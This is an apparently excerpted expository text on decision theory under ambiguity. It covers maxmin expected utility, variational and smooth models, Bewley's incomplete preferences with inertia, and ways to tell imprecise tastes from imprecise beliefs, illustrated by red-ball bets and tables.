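Uncertainty aversion requires that hedging between two equally good acts never makes the person worse off. This axiom brings in caution, since an optimist who valued each act by its *highest* expected utility would also have a complete ranking that satisfied certainty independence. They would value f at 0.6, g at 0.7 and the mixture at only 0.5, so they would avoid hedges.

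The theorem also covers the single-prior case, since both new conditions follow from full independence. C contains a single prior exactly when the ranking satisfies full independence. Gilboa and Marinacci report an equivalent condition, that an even mixture of two equally good acts is always just as good as either one.

The proof has four main steps.

1. Mixtures of constant acts are themselves constant, so certainty independence amounts to full independence among them. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem then supplies the utility function u.
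2. For each act f, continuity and completeness guarantee some constant act that the person considers exactly as good. Let V(f) be the expected utility of that constant act.
3. By certainty independence, multiplying all of an act's utilities by a positive number multiplies V by the same number, and adding a constant to them adds that constant to V. By uncertainty aversion, an even mixture of two acts is worth at least the average of their values.
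4. For each act there is then a flat surface that touches V at that act and never falls below V anywhere else. The slopes of the surface form a prior. C consists of these priors, their mixtures and the limits of those mixtures, and V is the lowest expected utility over C.

In the red-ball case, an act with utility x if the ball is red and y if it is not has value 0.3x + 0.7y when x is at least y, and 0.6x + 0.4y when x is at most y. The two linear pieces meet at the constant acts, where x = y. An observer can work out the person's range of probabilities for red from two answers. The person finds a sure utility of 0.3 as good as f, so their lowest probability of red is 0.3. They find a sure utility of 0.4 as good as g, so their highest is 1 − 0.4, or 0.6.

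Schmeidler had earlier proposed a theory that replaces probabilities with weights that need not add up to 1, such as 0.3 for red and 0.4 for not red. For these bets, his theory gives the same values as the maxmin rule. With three or more states, such weights cannot describe every set of priors. Gilboa and Marinacci give the example of a person who knows only that state 2 is at least twice as likely as state 3.

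A lottery has the same expected utility under every prior, so a maxmin person ranks lotteries as the standard theory requires. Laeven and Stadje (2023), in *A Rank-Dependent Theory for Decision under Risk and Ambiguity*, see this as a weakness of the model as a description of behaviour. People also violate independence when they know all the probabilities, a pattern called the Allais paradox, which the maxmin rule doesn't explain. Laeven and Stadje's theory also lets people weight known probabilities unevenly.

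### Ties that a small improvement breaks

The maxmin person is indifferent between f and a sure 0.3, but strictly prefers a sure 0.31 to f. If the utility of f rises by 0.01 in both states instead, they strictly prefer f to the sure 0.3. Small improvements like these break every tie, because adding a small amount to an act's utility in every state adds exactly that amount to its lowest expected utility. By contrast, someone who needed all the priors to agree would leave f unranked against a sure 0.4, and against a sure 0.41 as well.

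The improvement does have to apply in every state. If the person's range of probabilities for red ran from 0 to 1, f would be worth 0, and doubling the prize on red would leave it at 0. The person would then be indifferent between f and receiving nothing, even after an apparently large improvement to f. But they would also be indifferent between f and the doubled bet, so they would not consider the change an improvement, and the test would not apply.

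### What the set of priors describes

The theorem derives C from the person's preferences, so it does not show that C summarizes the person's information. Gilboa and colleagues note that C need not match any set of probabilities that someone has given the person.

Siniscalchi (2005), in *A Behavioral Characterization of Plausible Priors*, shows how far the two can come apart. A person might give some weight to the best case as well as the worst, a rule named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz. Suppose that the information about the red ball allows any probability from 0.15 to 0.75, and that the person gives the lowest expected utility a weight of ¾ and the highest a weight of ¼:

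- f is worth ¾ × 0.15 + ¼ × 0.75 = 0.3.
- g is worth ¾ × 0.25 + ¼ × 0.85 = 0.4.

These are the maxmin values for the range from 0.3 to 0.6, and the two rules agree on every other act that depends on the ball's colour. An observer cannot tell from choices among these acts whether the person has better information and is extremely cautious, or has worse information and is moderately cautious. So in general, the set C reflects both information and attitude.

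Siniscalchi calls a prior "plausible" if, for some collection of acts, it is the only prior that makes the person's choices fit expected utility. In our example, the plausible priors give red a probability of 0.3 for acts that pay more on red and 0.6 for acts that pay less on red, whichever of the two descriptions we start from. We therefore no longer have to choose between rival sets of priors. But if the person was told that the probability of red is between 0.15 and 0.75, the definition still can't recover that wider range.

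### Variational preferences

The maxmin rule treats priors as either in or out. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, let them count to different degrees:

V(f) = min over all priors P of [Σ P(s)U(f(s)) + c(P)].

Here c(P) is a nonnegative penalty on the prior P, and it is zero for at least one prior. The formula works as if an opponent picked the prior that would hurt the person most, but incurred a penalty for using the less plausible ones. If c is zero for every prior in C and infinite for all others, the formula becomes the maxmin rule.

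Strzalecki (2007) explains in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences* that these preferences satisfy a weaker form of certainty independence. If a person weakly prefers a mixture of f and a constant act to the same mixture with g in place of f, they must keep that preference when any other constant act is used in the same proportion. The preference may change if the proportion changes, so the size of the stakes can matter.

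Suppose someone's best guess is that red has probability 0.5, and they assign a penalty of (p − 0.5)² to any other probability p. For a bet that pays t if the ball is red, with t no greater than 1, the formula gives 0.5t − 0.25t².

| Stakes | Bet on red | Sure alternative | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.25 | 0.4 | Sure alternative |
| One tenth | 0.0475 | 0.04 | Bet |

Cutting both options to a tenth is the same as mixing them with a constant act worth 0, so certainty independence fails. The pattern is reasonable, since a person may worry about the odds when a lot is at stake but trust their best guess when the stakes are small.

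Macroeconomists often use a special case that Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent introduced, with c(P) = θR(P‖Q). Q is the person's best guess, R is relative entropy (a measure of how far P lies from Q), and a higher θ means more trust in Q. The value of an act then has a second expression, which contains only one prior:

V(f) = −θ log Σ Q(s) exp(−U(f(s))/θ).

With θ = 1 and Q giving each colour a probability of ½, either bet on Ellsberg's Urn I is worth about 0.38, compared with 0.5 for Urn II. So ambiguity aversion need not involve several priors. Strzalecki explains that this person applies expected utility both to lotteries and to acts whose only uncertainty is the state, but is more cautious about the acts.

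Maccheroni and colleagues say that the cost function c captures attitudes to ambiguity, whereas Laeven and Stadje describe it as an index of how plausible each prior is. Like C, c can mix information with attitude, since a prior can have a high cost either because there is evidence against it or because the person isn't much inclined to worry about it.

### The smooth model

In *A Smooth Model of Decision Making Under Ambiguity*, Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2002) set out to separate how informed a person is from how cautious they are. They object that when a modeller enlarges the set of priors in the maxmin rule, nobody can tell whether the person has become less informed or more cautious. The rule therefore offers no clear way to ask, for example, how an employment contract changes when the worker is more ambiguity averse than the employer but has the same information.

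In their model the person has a probability distribution μ over the priors themselves, and values an act by

V(f) = Σ μ(P) φ(Σ P(s)U(f(s))),

where the outer sum runs over the priors and the inner one over the states. The inner sum is the act's expected utility under one prior. The function φ then determines how much the person minds variation in that figure from prior to prior. If φ is a straight line, the person behaves as if they had a single prior, the average of all the priors weighted by μ. If φ is concave (it flattens as it rises), they are ambiguity averse.

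Suppose the probability of red is either 0.3 or 0.6, and the person thinks 0.6 is twice as likely as 0.3. The table lists the sure utility this person considers as good as each act, for increasingly cautious versions of φ.

| φ(x) | f | g | ½f + ½g |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −1/x | 0.45 | 0.467 | 0.5 |
| −1/x¹⁰ | 0.335 | 0.416 | 0.5 |
| Maxmin rule | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The rows differ only in the attitude to ambiguity, since the information is the same in each. As φ becomes more curved, the values approach those of the maxmin rule, which Klibanoff and colleagues treat as the extreme case of infinite ambiguity aversion. The hedge has the same value in every row because its expected utility is the same under both priors.

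The smooth model ranks every pair of acts. It does not in general satisfy certainty independence, and it implies uncertainty aversion only if φ is concave. To identify μ and φ separately, Klibanoff and colleagues assume that the person also has preferences over bets on which prior is correct, and that these preferences satisfy expected utility. For a manager who has consulted several experts, these would be bets on which expert is best informed.

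This separates information from attitude, but John may have no better basis for assigning probabilities to the five calculators than he had for choosing one of them. Applying the model also requires evidence about bets that may be impossible to settle, since nobody may ever find out which calculator was right.

### Is the worst prior too extreme?

Many critics think it unreasonable to judge an act only by its worst case. If John took the five calculators as his set of priors, he would decide about insurance as if his risk were 53 per cent, although three of the five give 27 per cent or less. A sixth calculator showing 40 per cent would change nothing, but one showing 60 per cent, however unreliable, would raise the amount he was willing to pay. A person who thought any mix of balls in Urn I was possible would choose even the smallest sure gain over a bet on either colour.

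One reply is that C need not contain every prior that the evidence allows. John might act on a range from 25 to 35 per cent because he distrusts the two highest figures. Gilboa and colleagues mention models in which the person applies the maxmin rule to only some of the priors that the evidence allows. They add that deciding what counts as hard evidence takes judgement, as does choosing a significance level in statistics. Maxmin behaviour therefore need not be extreme, but the rule then no longer determines how cautious John should be, because he has to decide that when he chooses the range.

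Others defend worst-case reasoning directly. Gilboa and Schmeidler cite the statistician Abraham Wald, who thought in 1950 that such a criterion was generally reasonable when no prior exists or the experimenter does not know it. Gilboa and Marinacci point out that computer scientists usually judge an algorithm by its worst case, since an average would depend on assumptions about the inputs. These precedents are most persuasive when the person has no grounds for treating some priors as more likely than others. John has such grounds if he knows that some calculators are better than others.

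People who find the rule too cautious can also use variational preferences or the smooth model, both of which take account of less pessimistic priors. The objection therefore applies to one way of completing the ranking and is not a reason for John to leave his insurance policies unranked.

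## Ambiguity that leaves options unranked

John, the smoker with five estimates of his risk of heart disease, could also choose not to combine them. Suppose an insurance policy is worth buying only if his risk is above some break-even level. If that level is 20 per cent, buying is better on all five estimates, and if it is 60 per cent, keeping the money is better on all five. At 40 per cent, buying is better on two estimates but not on the other three. John might then have no preference either way, even though his tastes are settled and he knows what he would do at each level of risk.

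The economist Truman Bewley circulated a theory of people who can't rank some options because of ambiguity in 1986 and published it in 2002. *Knightian Decision Theory* drops completeness from Anscombe and Aumann's framework and adds an assumption, which Bewley calls inertia, about what people do when they have no preference.

### Bewley's theorem

Bewley worked with strict preference. Gilboa and colleagues proved a version for weak preference, which is easier to compare with the maxmin theorem. They require weak preference to be transitive, continuous, monotone and non-trivial, and every act to be at least as good as itself. They also keep independence in full but require completeness only among constant acts.

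A preference meets all these conditions exactly when there are a non-constant utility function u and a non-empty, closed and convex set of priors C such that

f ≽ g if and only if Σ P(s)U(f(s)) ≥ Σ P(s)U(g(s)) for every P in C.

The preferences fix C uniquely, and they fix u except for its zero and its unit. This is the unanimity rule applied to beliefs.

If preferences over constant acts are complete, only beliefs can leave options unranked. This is a substantial assumption, because it excludes anyone who is unsure about both the odds and their own tolerance for risk.

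If the preference is complete, C contains a single prior and the theorem reduces to ordinary expected utility. Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon (2018), in *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction*, therefore describe ambiguity and incompleteness as two sides of the same phenomenon in this model, with the size of C measuring both. This equivalence depends on the unanimity rule, because a person who follows the maxmin rule can have the same C and still rank every pair of options.

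### Why the gaps take the form of priors

The proof resembles the one for incomplete tastes. Completeness and independence among constant acts give a single utility function u, so we can describe each act by its list of utilities, one for each state.

Whether f ≽ g then depends only on the differences between the two lists. Suppose that in every state, the utility of f minus that of g equals the utility of f′ minus that of g′. Then ½f + ½g′ has the same utility in every state as ½g + ½f′, so by monotonicity the person is indifferent between these mixtures. By independence, f ≽ g holds exactly when ½f + ½g′ ≽ ½g + ½g′. Replacing ½f + ½g′ with ½g + ½f′ gives the equivalent condition ½g + ½f′ ≽ ½g + ½g′, which by independence holds exactly when f′ ≽ g′.

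The favourable lists of differences, together with their positive multiples, form a closed convex cone. As before, flat surfaces through the origin bound the cone, and each surface gives every state a weight. By monotonicity, the cone contains every list that gains in one state and loses in none, so no weight can be negative. Dividing the weights by their total turns them into probabilities, so each surface defines a prior.

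For the two red-ball bets, f − g is a gain of 1 if the ball is red and a loss of 1 if it is not. This averages to a loss of 0.4 if the probability of red is 0.3, and to a gain of 0.2 if it is 0.6. Neither f − g nor g − f is in the cone, so f and g are unranked.

### The red ball under two rules

The bet f pays 1 if the ball is red, and the probability of red is anywhere from 0.3 to 0.6. Someone who follows the unanimity rule prefers f to any sure utility up to 0.3 and prefers any sure utility of 0.6 or more to f. They leave f unranked against everything strictly between. (At exactly 0.3, f ties at one prior and wins at the others. This is enough for a strict preference in the version of Gilboa and colleagues, but not in Bewley's, where f has to win at every prior.)

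Small improvements to a sure amount inside the range leave it unranked against f. A sure 0.4, for example, has to rise by 0.2 before the person prefers it to f. A maxmin person with the same priors switches from f to the sure amount at a single threshold, 0.3.

| Comparison | Unanimity rule | Maxmin rule |
|---|---|---|
| f or a sure 0.25 | f | f |
| f or a sure 0.4 | Unranked | Sure 0.4 |
| f or a sure 0.41 | Unranked | Sure 0.41 |
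| f or a sure 0.65 | Sure 0.65 | Sure 0.65 |
| f or g | Unranked | g |
| g or ½f + ½g | Unranked | ½f + ½g |

The last two rows show the preference for hedging that makes the maxmin person violate independence. The unanimity person doesn't rank the options in either pair, and so has no preference that mixing could reverse.

| Axiom | Unanimity rule | Maxmin rule |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Among constant acts only | Among all acts |
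| Independence | When mixing with any act | When mixing with a constant act only |
| Uncertainty aversion | Follows from independence | A separate assumption |
| Transitivity, continuity, monotonicity, non-triviality | Kept | Kept |

Gilboa and colleagues defend full independence for a ranking that includes only the preferences a person can justify to others. Someone with a convincing argument that f is at least as good as g can extend it to mixtures by adding the usual coin-toss argument. The maxmin person who chooses g over f has no such argument to extend, because some of their priors favour f.

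Keeping independence has a drawback in the case of Ellsberg's urns. The unanimity person has no strict preference for the known urn, so if they keep choosing it, the reason must be something other than this ranking.

### The inertia assumption

The ranking often does not determine a choice. Lopomo and colleagues distinguish maximal options from optimal ones. An option is maximal if the person strictly prefers nothing else on the menu to it, and optimal if it is at least as good as everything else on the menu. A finite menu always contains a maximal option but may not contain an optimal one. If the menu contains only f and g, both bets are maximal and neither is optimal.

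Bewley's inertia assumption fills part of this gap. It states that a person leaves the status quo only for an alternative they prefer to it. Someone who can swap f for g keeps f, and someone who can swap g for f keeps g. A maxmin person would end up with g in both cases, unless swapping were costly. Inertia also creates a spread between buying and selling prices. A person gives up at most 0.3 of sure utility to get f, but once they hold f they want at least 0.6 to part with it. Rigotti and Shannon (2005), in *Uncertainty and Risk in Financial Markets*, study markets in which people have Bewley's incomplete preferences.

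Inertia does not follow from the theorem, whose axioms do not involve a status quo. Two people with the same u and the same C have the same preferences, and both satisfy every axiom. But if one always keeps what they have when they cannot rank the alternatives, while the other tosses a coin, only the first satisfies inertia. *Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty* (2020) likewise treats inertia as an optional further condition on an incomplete preference.

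Some theorists instead build the status quo into the meaning of preference. In *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning*, Echenique, Miyashita and colleagues (2020) allow f ≻ g to mean either that the person judges f better than g with enough conviction, or that they choose f when g is the default. Under the second interpretation, inertia is true by definition, but whether choices made against a default satisfy Bewley's axioms becomes an empirical question.

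The inertia assumption also needs a clear status quo. If someone must bet on red or against red and holds neither bet, inertia gives no guidance. It also doesn't determine a choice when several alternatives beat the status quo. A person with a sure 0.25 prefers both f and g to it but does not rank the two bets. In the published version, *Knightian decision theory. I* (2002), Bewley's central problem is to make inertia precise and defend it as rational, and he gives three formulations.

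A person who keeps the status quo unless they rank another option above it never goes against their own ranking, so this inertia is permissible. But switching to an option they leave unranked against the status quo is also permissible. Showing that a rational person *should* stay put therefore requires a further reason, such as the effort or expense of changing plans.

### What an incomplete ordering claims about behaviour

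In Bewley's view, the preference ordering belongs to a model that "explains some but not all behavior". In this model, people never choose against the ordering, but it does not capture every preference they state or feel. Someone may strongly prefer f to g although the model leaves the two unranked, and Bewley does not count this as evidence against the model. Choices between unranked options may even be erratic and intransitive.

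This follows from how Bewley understands rationality. For him, a rational person uses reason and all available information to further their own interests and values as best they can. If that person has a preference, their behaviour serves it. Economists also use "rationality" for the converse idea, that all behaviour serves some preference. Bewley thinks this is probably false unless one makes it true by definition, in which case people always do what they want, even when someone forces them with threats of violence. He considers an intransitive series of choices irrational only if we insist on reading some unchanging goal into it.

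Because the model leaves some options unranked, it rules out fewer choices. In the red-ball case, taking a sure 0.25 over f would contradict it, but no single choice between f and a sure 0.4 could. An observer who does not know the person's priors could also explain away an apparent violation by widening C. Inertia makes the theory easier to test, because it predicts that people will keep either of two unranked options if they start with it. But a failure of that prediction would be evidence only against inertia, not against the representation theorem.

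### Letting stakes and confidence matter

Bewley's rule gives every prior in C a veto, however slight the disagreement. Faro (2014), in *Variational Bewley Preferences*, considers the chair of a central bank whose advisers disagree about a policy. One group expects a substantial gain and the other a tiny loss. Under unanimity, the chair cannot prefer the policy to the status quo. Faro lets the chair ignore small losses predicted by less trusted advisers:

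f ≽ g if and only if Σ P(s)U(f(s)) + η(P) ≥ Σ P(s)U(g(s)) for every prior P.

Here η(P) is the largest expected loss that the person will accept under P. It is zero for at least one prior. Bewley's rule is the case where η is zero inside C and infinite outside it. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) uses Faro's preferences because they allow for gradual perceptions of ambiguity.

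Let p be the probability of red, and let η be (p − 0.5)², the same penalty as in the earlier example of variational preferences. The person does not rank f against a sure 0.4. If we cut both options to a tenth, they prefer f, because any expected loss is small enough for them to accept, whichever prior is used. Full independence therefore fails, although any weak preference at full stakes still holds at smaller stakes.

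Transitivity can fail too. This person finds f at least as good as a sure 0.25, and a sure 0.25 at least as good as a bet that pays 0.375 if the ball is not red, but leaves f unranked against that last bet. Under the prior that makes red impossible, choosing f over the sure 0.25 loses 0.25, and choosing the sure 0.25 over the last bet loses 0.125. Since η is 0.25 at that prior, the person accepts each loss but not the combined loss of 0.375. Faro proves that adding either transitivity or full independence reduces the model to Bewley's rule, and that adding completeness leaves a single prior.

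Hill's (2016) *Incomplete preferences and confidence* ties gaps in preferences more directly to the stakes. Suppose someone has seen 15 draws, with replacement, from an urn of black and white balls, and nine were black. One bet on the next draw pays $15 on black and loses $10 on white. Another pays $1.5 million on black and loses $1 million on white. Both have a positive expected value if the probability of black is above 0.4. On this evidence, the person might accept the small bet but be unable to rank the large one against not betting.

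This pattern violates independence, because the small bet is a scaled-down version of the large one. Hill's explanation is that people form a preference only when their confidence in the relevant beliefs is high enough for the stakes. He requires independence and transitivity to hold only among options the person ranks, so a preference can disappear as the stakes rise but cannot reverse.

Hill's example also weakens the defence of independence based on justifiable preferences. The draws support the small bet at a 10 per cent significance level, but it is reasonable to demand a stricter test before risking $1 million. An argument that convinces others at low stakes may therefore fail to convince them at high stakes. Defenders of independence can reply that the evidence is equally strong in both cases, but they then have to choose one standard of proof for every decision.

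### Comparing ranges of values

In Bewley's model, a person compares two acts prior by prior, working out how both would do under the same assumptions. Echenique and colleagues model someone who knows only the range of values each act could have. In the simplest version of their twofold rule, the person prefers f to g only if the lowest expected utility of f exceeds the highest expected utility of g.

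A person who compares only the ranges of expected utility may fail to see that one option is better in every state. In the red-ball case, adding 0.1 to the utility of f in both states raises its range from 0.3–0.6 to 0.4–0.7. The two ranges overlap, so the person leaves the original and improved bets unranked. Echenique and colleagues apply this rule to second-price auctions, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Bidding one's true valuation is at least as good as any other bid, whatever the rivals do. A bidder with Bewley's preferences can recognise this, but one who compares only ranges may not. The rule satisfies full independence or monotonicity only when it reduces to expected utility with a single prior.

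*Unanimity of two selves in decision making* (Bardier, Dong-Xuan and Nguyen, 2024) also uses only the ends of each range, but its rule is less demanding. A person prefers f to g if f has both the higher worst case and the higher best case. All three rules give the same result when f is compared with a sure amount, apart from ties at the ends of the range, but they differ when both options are uncertain.

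| Rule | g (0.4 to 0.7) or f (0.3 to 0.6) | f plus 0.1 in every state, or f |
|---|---|---|
| Bewley's unanimity rule | Unranked | f plus 0.1 |
| Twofold rule | Unranked | Unranked |
| Higher worst case and higher best case | g | f plus 0.1 |

The person in the bottom row prefers g to f even though f is better under some of their priors. They leave fewer pairs of options unranked because their ranking doesn't account for g being at its best exactly when f is at its worst.

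### Several sets of priors

*Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (Nakamura and Yanagita, 2025) keeps full independence and generalises Bewley's rule in another direction. In their model, a person has several sets of priors, like a panel of advisers who are each unsure of the odds. The person weakly prefers f to g if, for at least one set, the expected utility of f is at least as high as that of g under every prior in the set. Bewley's rule is the case with only one set.

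Suppose one adviser puts the probability of red between 0.3 and 0.45, and another puts it between 0.4 and 0.6. The first adviser's range is enough to rank a sure utility of 0.5 above f. Bewley's rule, applied to the whole range from 0.3 to 0.6, leaves them unranked. When the advisers' ranges are considered separately, f is unranked only against sure utilities strictly between 0.4 and 0.45.

If the advisers' ranges do not overlap, the person's preferences are inconsistent. With ranges of 0.3 to 0.4 and 0.5 to 0.6, the person considers a sure 0.4 at least as good as f and f at least as good as a sure 0.5, yet prefers 0.5 to 0.4. Nakamura and Yanagita prove that the person avoids such reversals among constant acts exactly when every two sets share a prior.

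At the other extreme, each set contains one prior, so a single favourable prior is enough for a weak preference. This is the "justifiable" rule of Ehud Lehrer and Roee Teper. It ranks every pair of acts, but it is not transitive. With priors from 0.3 to 0.6, the person is indifferent between f and a sure 0.4, and between f and a sure 0.5, but strictly prefers 0.5 to 0.4. The rule treats every pair that Bewley's rule leaves unranked as a tie. Nakamura and Yanagita show that when there are only two states, as in the red-ball case, a person of this general kind who ranks every pair of acts and avoids reversals among constant acts must have a single prior.

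## Telling imprecise tastes from imprecise beliefs

In Bewley's model, every gap in a person's ranking comes from beliefs, while in the model of Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, every gap comes from tastes. In many real decisions, gaps could come from both. An investor, for example, may be unsure both how the market works and how much risk to take. *Optimal Consumption–Investment Problems under Time-Varying Incomplete Preferences* (2023) treats these as separate problems that can occur together, and McCarthy and colleagues note that gaps in a ranking of acts can come from beliefs, tastes or both.

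Suppose an observer knows how a person ranks all acts, including which pairs the person leaves unranked, but doesn't know the person's priors or utility functions. The observer can find out whether the gaps come from tastes or beliefs by looking at how the person compares options in two groups, one where beliefs make no difference and one where tastes make no difference.

### Constant acts and two-prize bets

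Constant acts remove beliefs, so any gap among them must come from tastes.

Bets with only two prizes remove tastes. Take two prizes x and y, where the person strictly prefers x. A bet on an event E pays x if E happens and y if it does not. The observer asks the person to compare this bet with a lottery that pays x with a known probability r and y otherwise. If the person's probability for E is π and their utility function is u, the bet's expected utility minus the lottery's is

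(π − r)(u(x) − u(y)).

The second bracket is positive under every utility function, because the person prefers x to y. The bet is therefore better than the lottery exactly when π is greater than r, whatever the person's attitude to risk. If the person leaves the two unranked, their priors must differ on whether the probability of E is greater than r. The same reasoning applies to two bets with the same two prizes on different events.

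| | Ranks all two-prize bets | Leaves some two-prize bets unranked |
|---|---|---|
| **Ranks all constant acts** | No gaps | Imprecise beliefs |
| **Leaves some constant acts unranked** | Imprecise tastes | Both |

Karni and Vierø use the two groups to measure each kind of imprecision. Their measure of belief incompleteness for an event is the width of the range of r over which the person does not rank the bet against the lottery. They prove that this width equals the person's highest probability for the event minus the lowest. In the red-ball case, where the probability of red ranges from 0.3 to 0.6, the measure is 0.3. It would be the same whether the prizes were 100 and nothing or a holiday and a cup of tea.

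They measure taste incompleteness by the width of the range of sure sums that the person does not rank against a given lottery. For the coin flip for 100, the person with the utility functions x and √x leaves sure sums between 25 and 50 unranked, so the measure is 25. Unlike the belief measure, it depends on the lottery, and it needs prizes that can vary continuously, such as money.

### Why a range of prices is not enough

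Comparing a bet with a sure sum belongs to neither group, because the sum a person would accept in place of the bet depends on both beliefs and tastes. Suppose a bet pays 100 if the ball is red and nothing otherwise. The table lists the sure sum that is exactly as good as the bet for each combination of probability and utility function.

| Probability of red | Utility x | Utility √x |
|---|---|---|
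| 0.3 | 30 | 9 |
| 0.6 | 60 | 36 |

A person with both utility functions and the full range of priors does not rank the bet against any sum between 9 and 60, a range of 51. For a person with the same priors but only the utility function x, the range is from 30 to 60, a width of 30. For a person with only √x, it is from 9 to 36, a width of 27. These last two people have identical beliefs and precise tastes, but an observer who used the widths to measure the imprecision of their beliefs would wrongly conclude that the beliefs differed.

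Karni and Vierø divide the width of the price range into two parts. The first is the width of the probability range multiplied by the stakes, here 0.3 × 100 = 30. The second is the highest risk premium at the lowest probability minus the lowest risk premium at the highest probability, where a lottery's risk premium is its average payout minus the sure sum the person considers just as good. For the person with both utility functions, the second part is 21 − 0 = 21, which brings the total to 51. For the person with only √x, it is 21 − 24 = −3, even though that person's tastes are precise. The price range is therefore not simply the sum of a belief gap and a taste gap.

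Small stakes reduce the problem. If the bet pays 101 on red and 100 otherwise, the person with both utility functions leaves it unranked against sums from about 100.2995 to 100.6. This range is 0.3005 wide, almost the same width as the person's range of probabilities. Any smooth utility function is nearly a straight line over so small a range of money, so attitudes to risk hardly matter. Karni and Vierø prove that the width of the price range, divided by the stakes, approaches the width of the probability range as the stakes shrink to zero.

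### One prior with several utility functions

Ok, Ortoleva and Riella (2012), in *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty*, call the two sources indecisiveness in beliefs and indecisiveness in tastes. Bewley had already given axioms for the first. For the second, they characterise a model in which the person has one prior P and a set of utility functions, and

f ≽ g if and only if Σ P(s)U(f(s)) ≥ Σ P(s)U(g(s)) for every utility function in the set.

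This result extends the theorem of Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok from lotteries to acts. Besides independence and continuity, it needs a condition called reduction. Reduction requires that for every act f there are weights α(s), one for each state and adding up to 1, such that the person is indifferent between f and the lottery Σ α(s)f(s).

Suppose a person does not rank a holiday in Rome against a new piano. An act gives them the holiday if the ball is red and the piano if it is not. Under reduction, they find some lottery between the two prizes, perhaps with a 0.45 chance of the holiday, exactly as good as the act. They can replace their uncertainty about the ball with known odds, although they still don't rank the prizes. Someone whose probability of red ranges from 0.3 to 0.6 violates reduction, because no single lottery between 100 and nothing is exactly as good, at every prior in that range,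 as a bet that pays 100 on red.

The reduction axiom allows the weights to differ from act to act, but independence prevents this. Consider two acts that both yield r if the ball is not red. If it is red, the first yields p and the second yields q. Suppose that red has weight α in the first act and β in the second. By independence, an even mixture of the two acts is as good as a lottery in which p has probability α/2, q has probability β/2, and r has the remaining probability. The mixture is also an act, which yields ½p + ½q if the ball is red, so by reduction it is as good as some lottery in which p and q have equal probability. Unless the person is indifferent between lotteries with different proportions of p, q and r, α must equal β. A little more algebra covers the exceptions. Red therefore has the same weight in every act, and the weights for all the states form the single prior P.

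Ok and colleagues then show that, given independence and continuity, preferences have a partial completeness property exactly when they fit either this model or Bewley's. Someone with such preferences may have imprecise tastes or imprecise beliefs, but not both. The property holds in both models because a person with one prior ranks all two-prize bets, and a person with one utility function ranks all constant acts.

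The result gives an observer reason to attribute all the gaps to one source, but only if the person meets the condition. The patient with no preference between two treatments already has a gap in their tastes. If they also doubted the doctor's survival figures, they would have gaps in both groups, and neither model would describe their preferences.

### Several priors and several utility functions

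Galaabaatar and Karni (2013), in *Subjective Expected Utility With Incomplete Preferences*, gave two sets of axioms for people with both kinds of imprecision. In the version that Karni and Vierø use, the person has a set of priors and a separate set of utility functions, and

f ≻ g if and only if Σ P(s)U(f(s)) > Σ P(s)U(g(s)) for every prior and every utility function.

The joint model of imprecise tastes and beliefs reduces to Bewley's model if there is only one utility function, and to the model with imprecise tastes alone if there is only one prior. The early theorems for the joint model required a finite set of prizes, which excludes money in arbitrary amounts. Hara and Riella (2023), in *Multiple tastes and beliefs with an infinite prize space*, extended the theory to infinite sets of prizes.

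The formula combines every prior with every utility function. A more general model uses a set of pairs, in which each prior comes with its own utility function. This model would suit a person who relies on two advisers and prefers one option to another only when both advisers do. The following example adapts one from *A Representation of Partially Ordered Preferences* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 1995). There are three prizes. Everyone values the worst at 0 and the best at 1, but the two advisers, Ana and Ben, disagree about the value of the middle prize and about the chance of rain.

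| | Chance of rain | Utility of middle prize | Value of ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Ben | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.27 |

The ticket in the last column gives a 0.9 chance of the best prize if it rains and the worst prize otherwise. Ana and Ben both value the middle prize above the ticket, so a person who follows their joint advice prefers the middle prize. But with Ben's chance of rain and Ana's utilities, the ticket is worth 0.27 and the middle prize 0.1. A person who considers every combination of Ana's and Ben's probabilities and utilities therefore leaves the two options unranked.

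The observer cannot distinguish these two people using the diagnostic groups. Both leave the middle prize unranked against lotteries that give the best prize with a probability between 0.1 and 0.4, and both leave a bet on rain unranked against lotteries with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3. The observer learns how imprecise their tastes and beliefs are, but not which belief goes with which taste. To find that out, the observer needs a comparison that involves both tastes and beliefs, such as the ticket against the middle prize.

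### The two boxes

The philosopher Caspar Hare devised a case in which tastes and beliefs both matter. A coin toss has determined the contents of two closed boxes. If the coin landed heads, prize A is in the left box and prize B is in the right. If it landed tails, the prizes are swapped. Someone then adds a small bonus, worth 1 unit of utility, to the left box. A person who does not rank A against B may take one box without knowing how the coin landed.

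Let p be the probability of heads and let d be the utility of A minus the utility of B. The left box is better by d + 1 on heads and by 1 − d on tails, so its expected advantage is

p(d + 1) + (1 − p)(1 − d) = 1 + (2p − 1)d.

If p is exactly 0.5, the second term disappears and the left box is better by 1 under every utility function. The person should then prefer the left box, however unsure they are about A and B. If p could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 and d anywhere from −10 to 10, the left box's advantage ranges from −1 to 3, so the boxes are unranked.

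| Probability of heads | Utility of A minus utility of B | Advantage of left box | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −10 to 10 | 1 | Left box |
| 0.6 | −10 to 10 | −1 to 3 | Unranked |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 10 | −1 to 3 | Unranked |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | −10 to 10 | −1 to 3 | Unranked |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | −4 to 4 | 0.2 to 1.8 | Left box |

The three people who leave the boxes unranked have the same range of advantages for different reasons. One has only imprecise tastes, one has only imprecise beliefs, and one has both. An observer who knows only that they do not rank the boxes cannot tell them apart. But comparing A with B reveals the imprecise tastes, and comparing a two-prize bet on heads with lotteries reveals the imprecise beliefs. The person in the last row has gaps in both groups but still ranks the boxes, because the bonus outweighs any disadvantage that their beliefs and tastes allow.

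Even with a fair coin, some philosophers would not require the person to take the left box. Bales and colleagues defend a principle called Competitiveness, which permits an option if its outcome in every state is not worse than any alternative's. On heads, the right box contains B and the left contains A plus the bonus. The person does not prefer A plus the bonus to B, since the bonus is too small to settle the choice. The same is true on tails, with the prizes reversed, so Competitiveness permits taking the right box.

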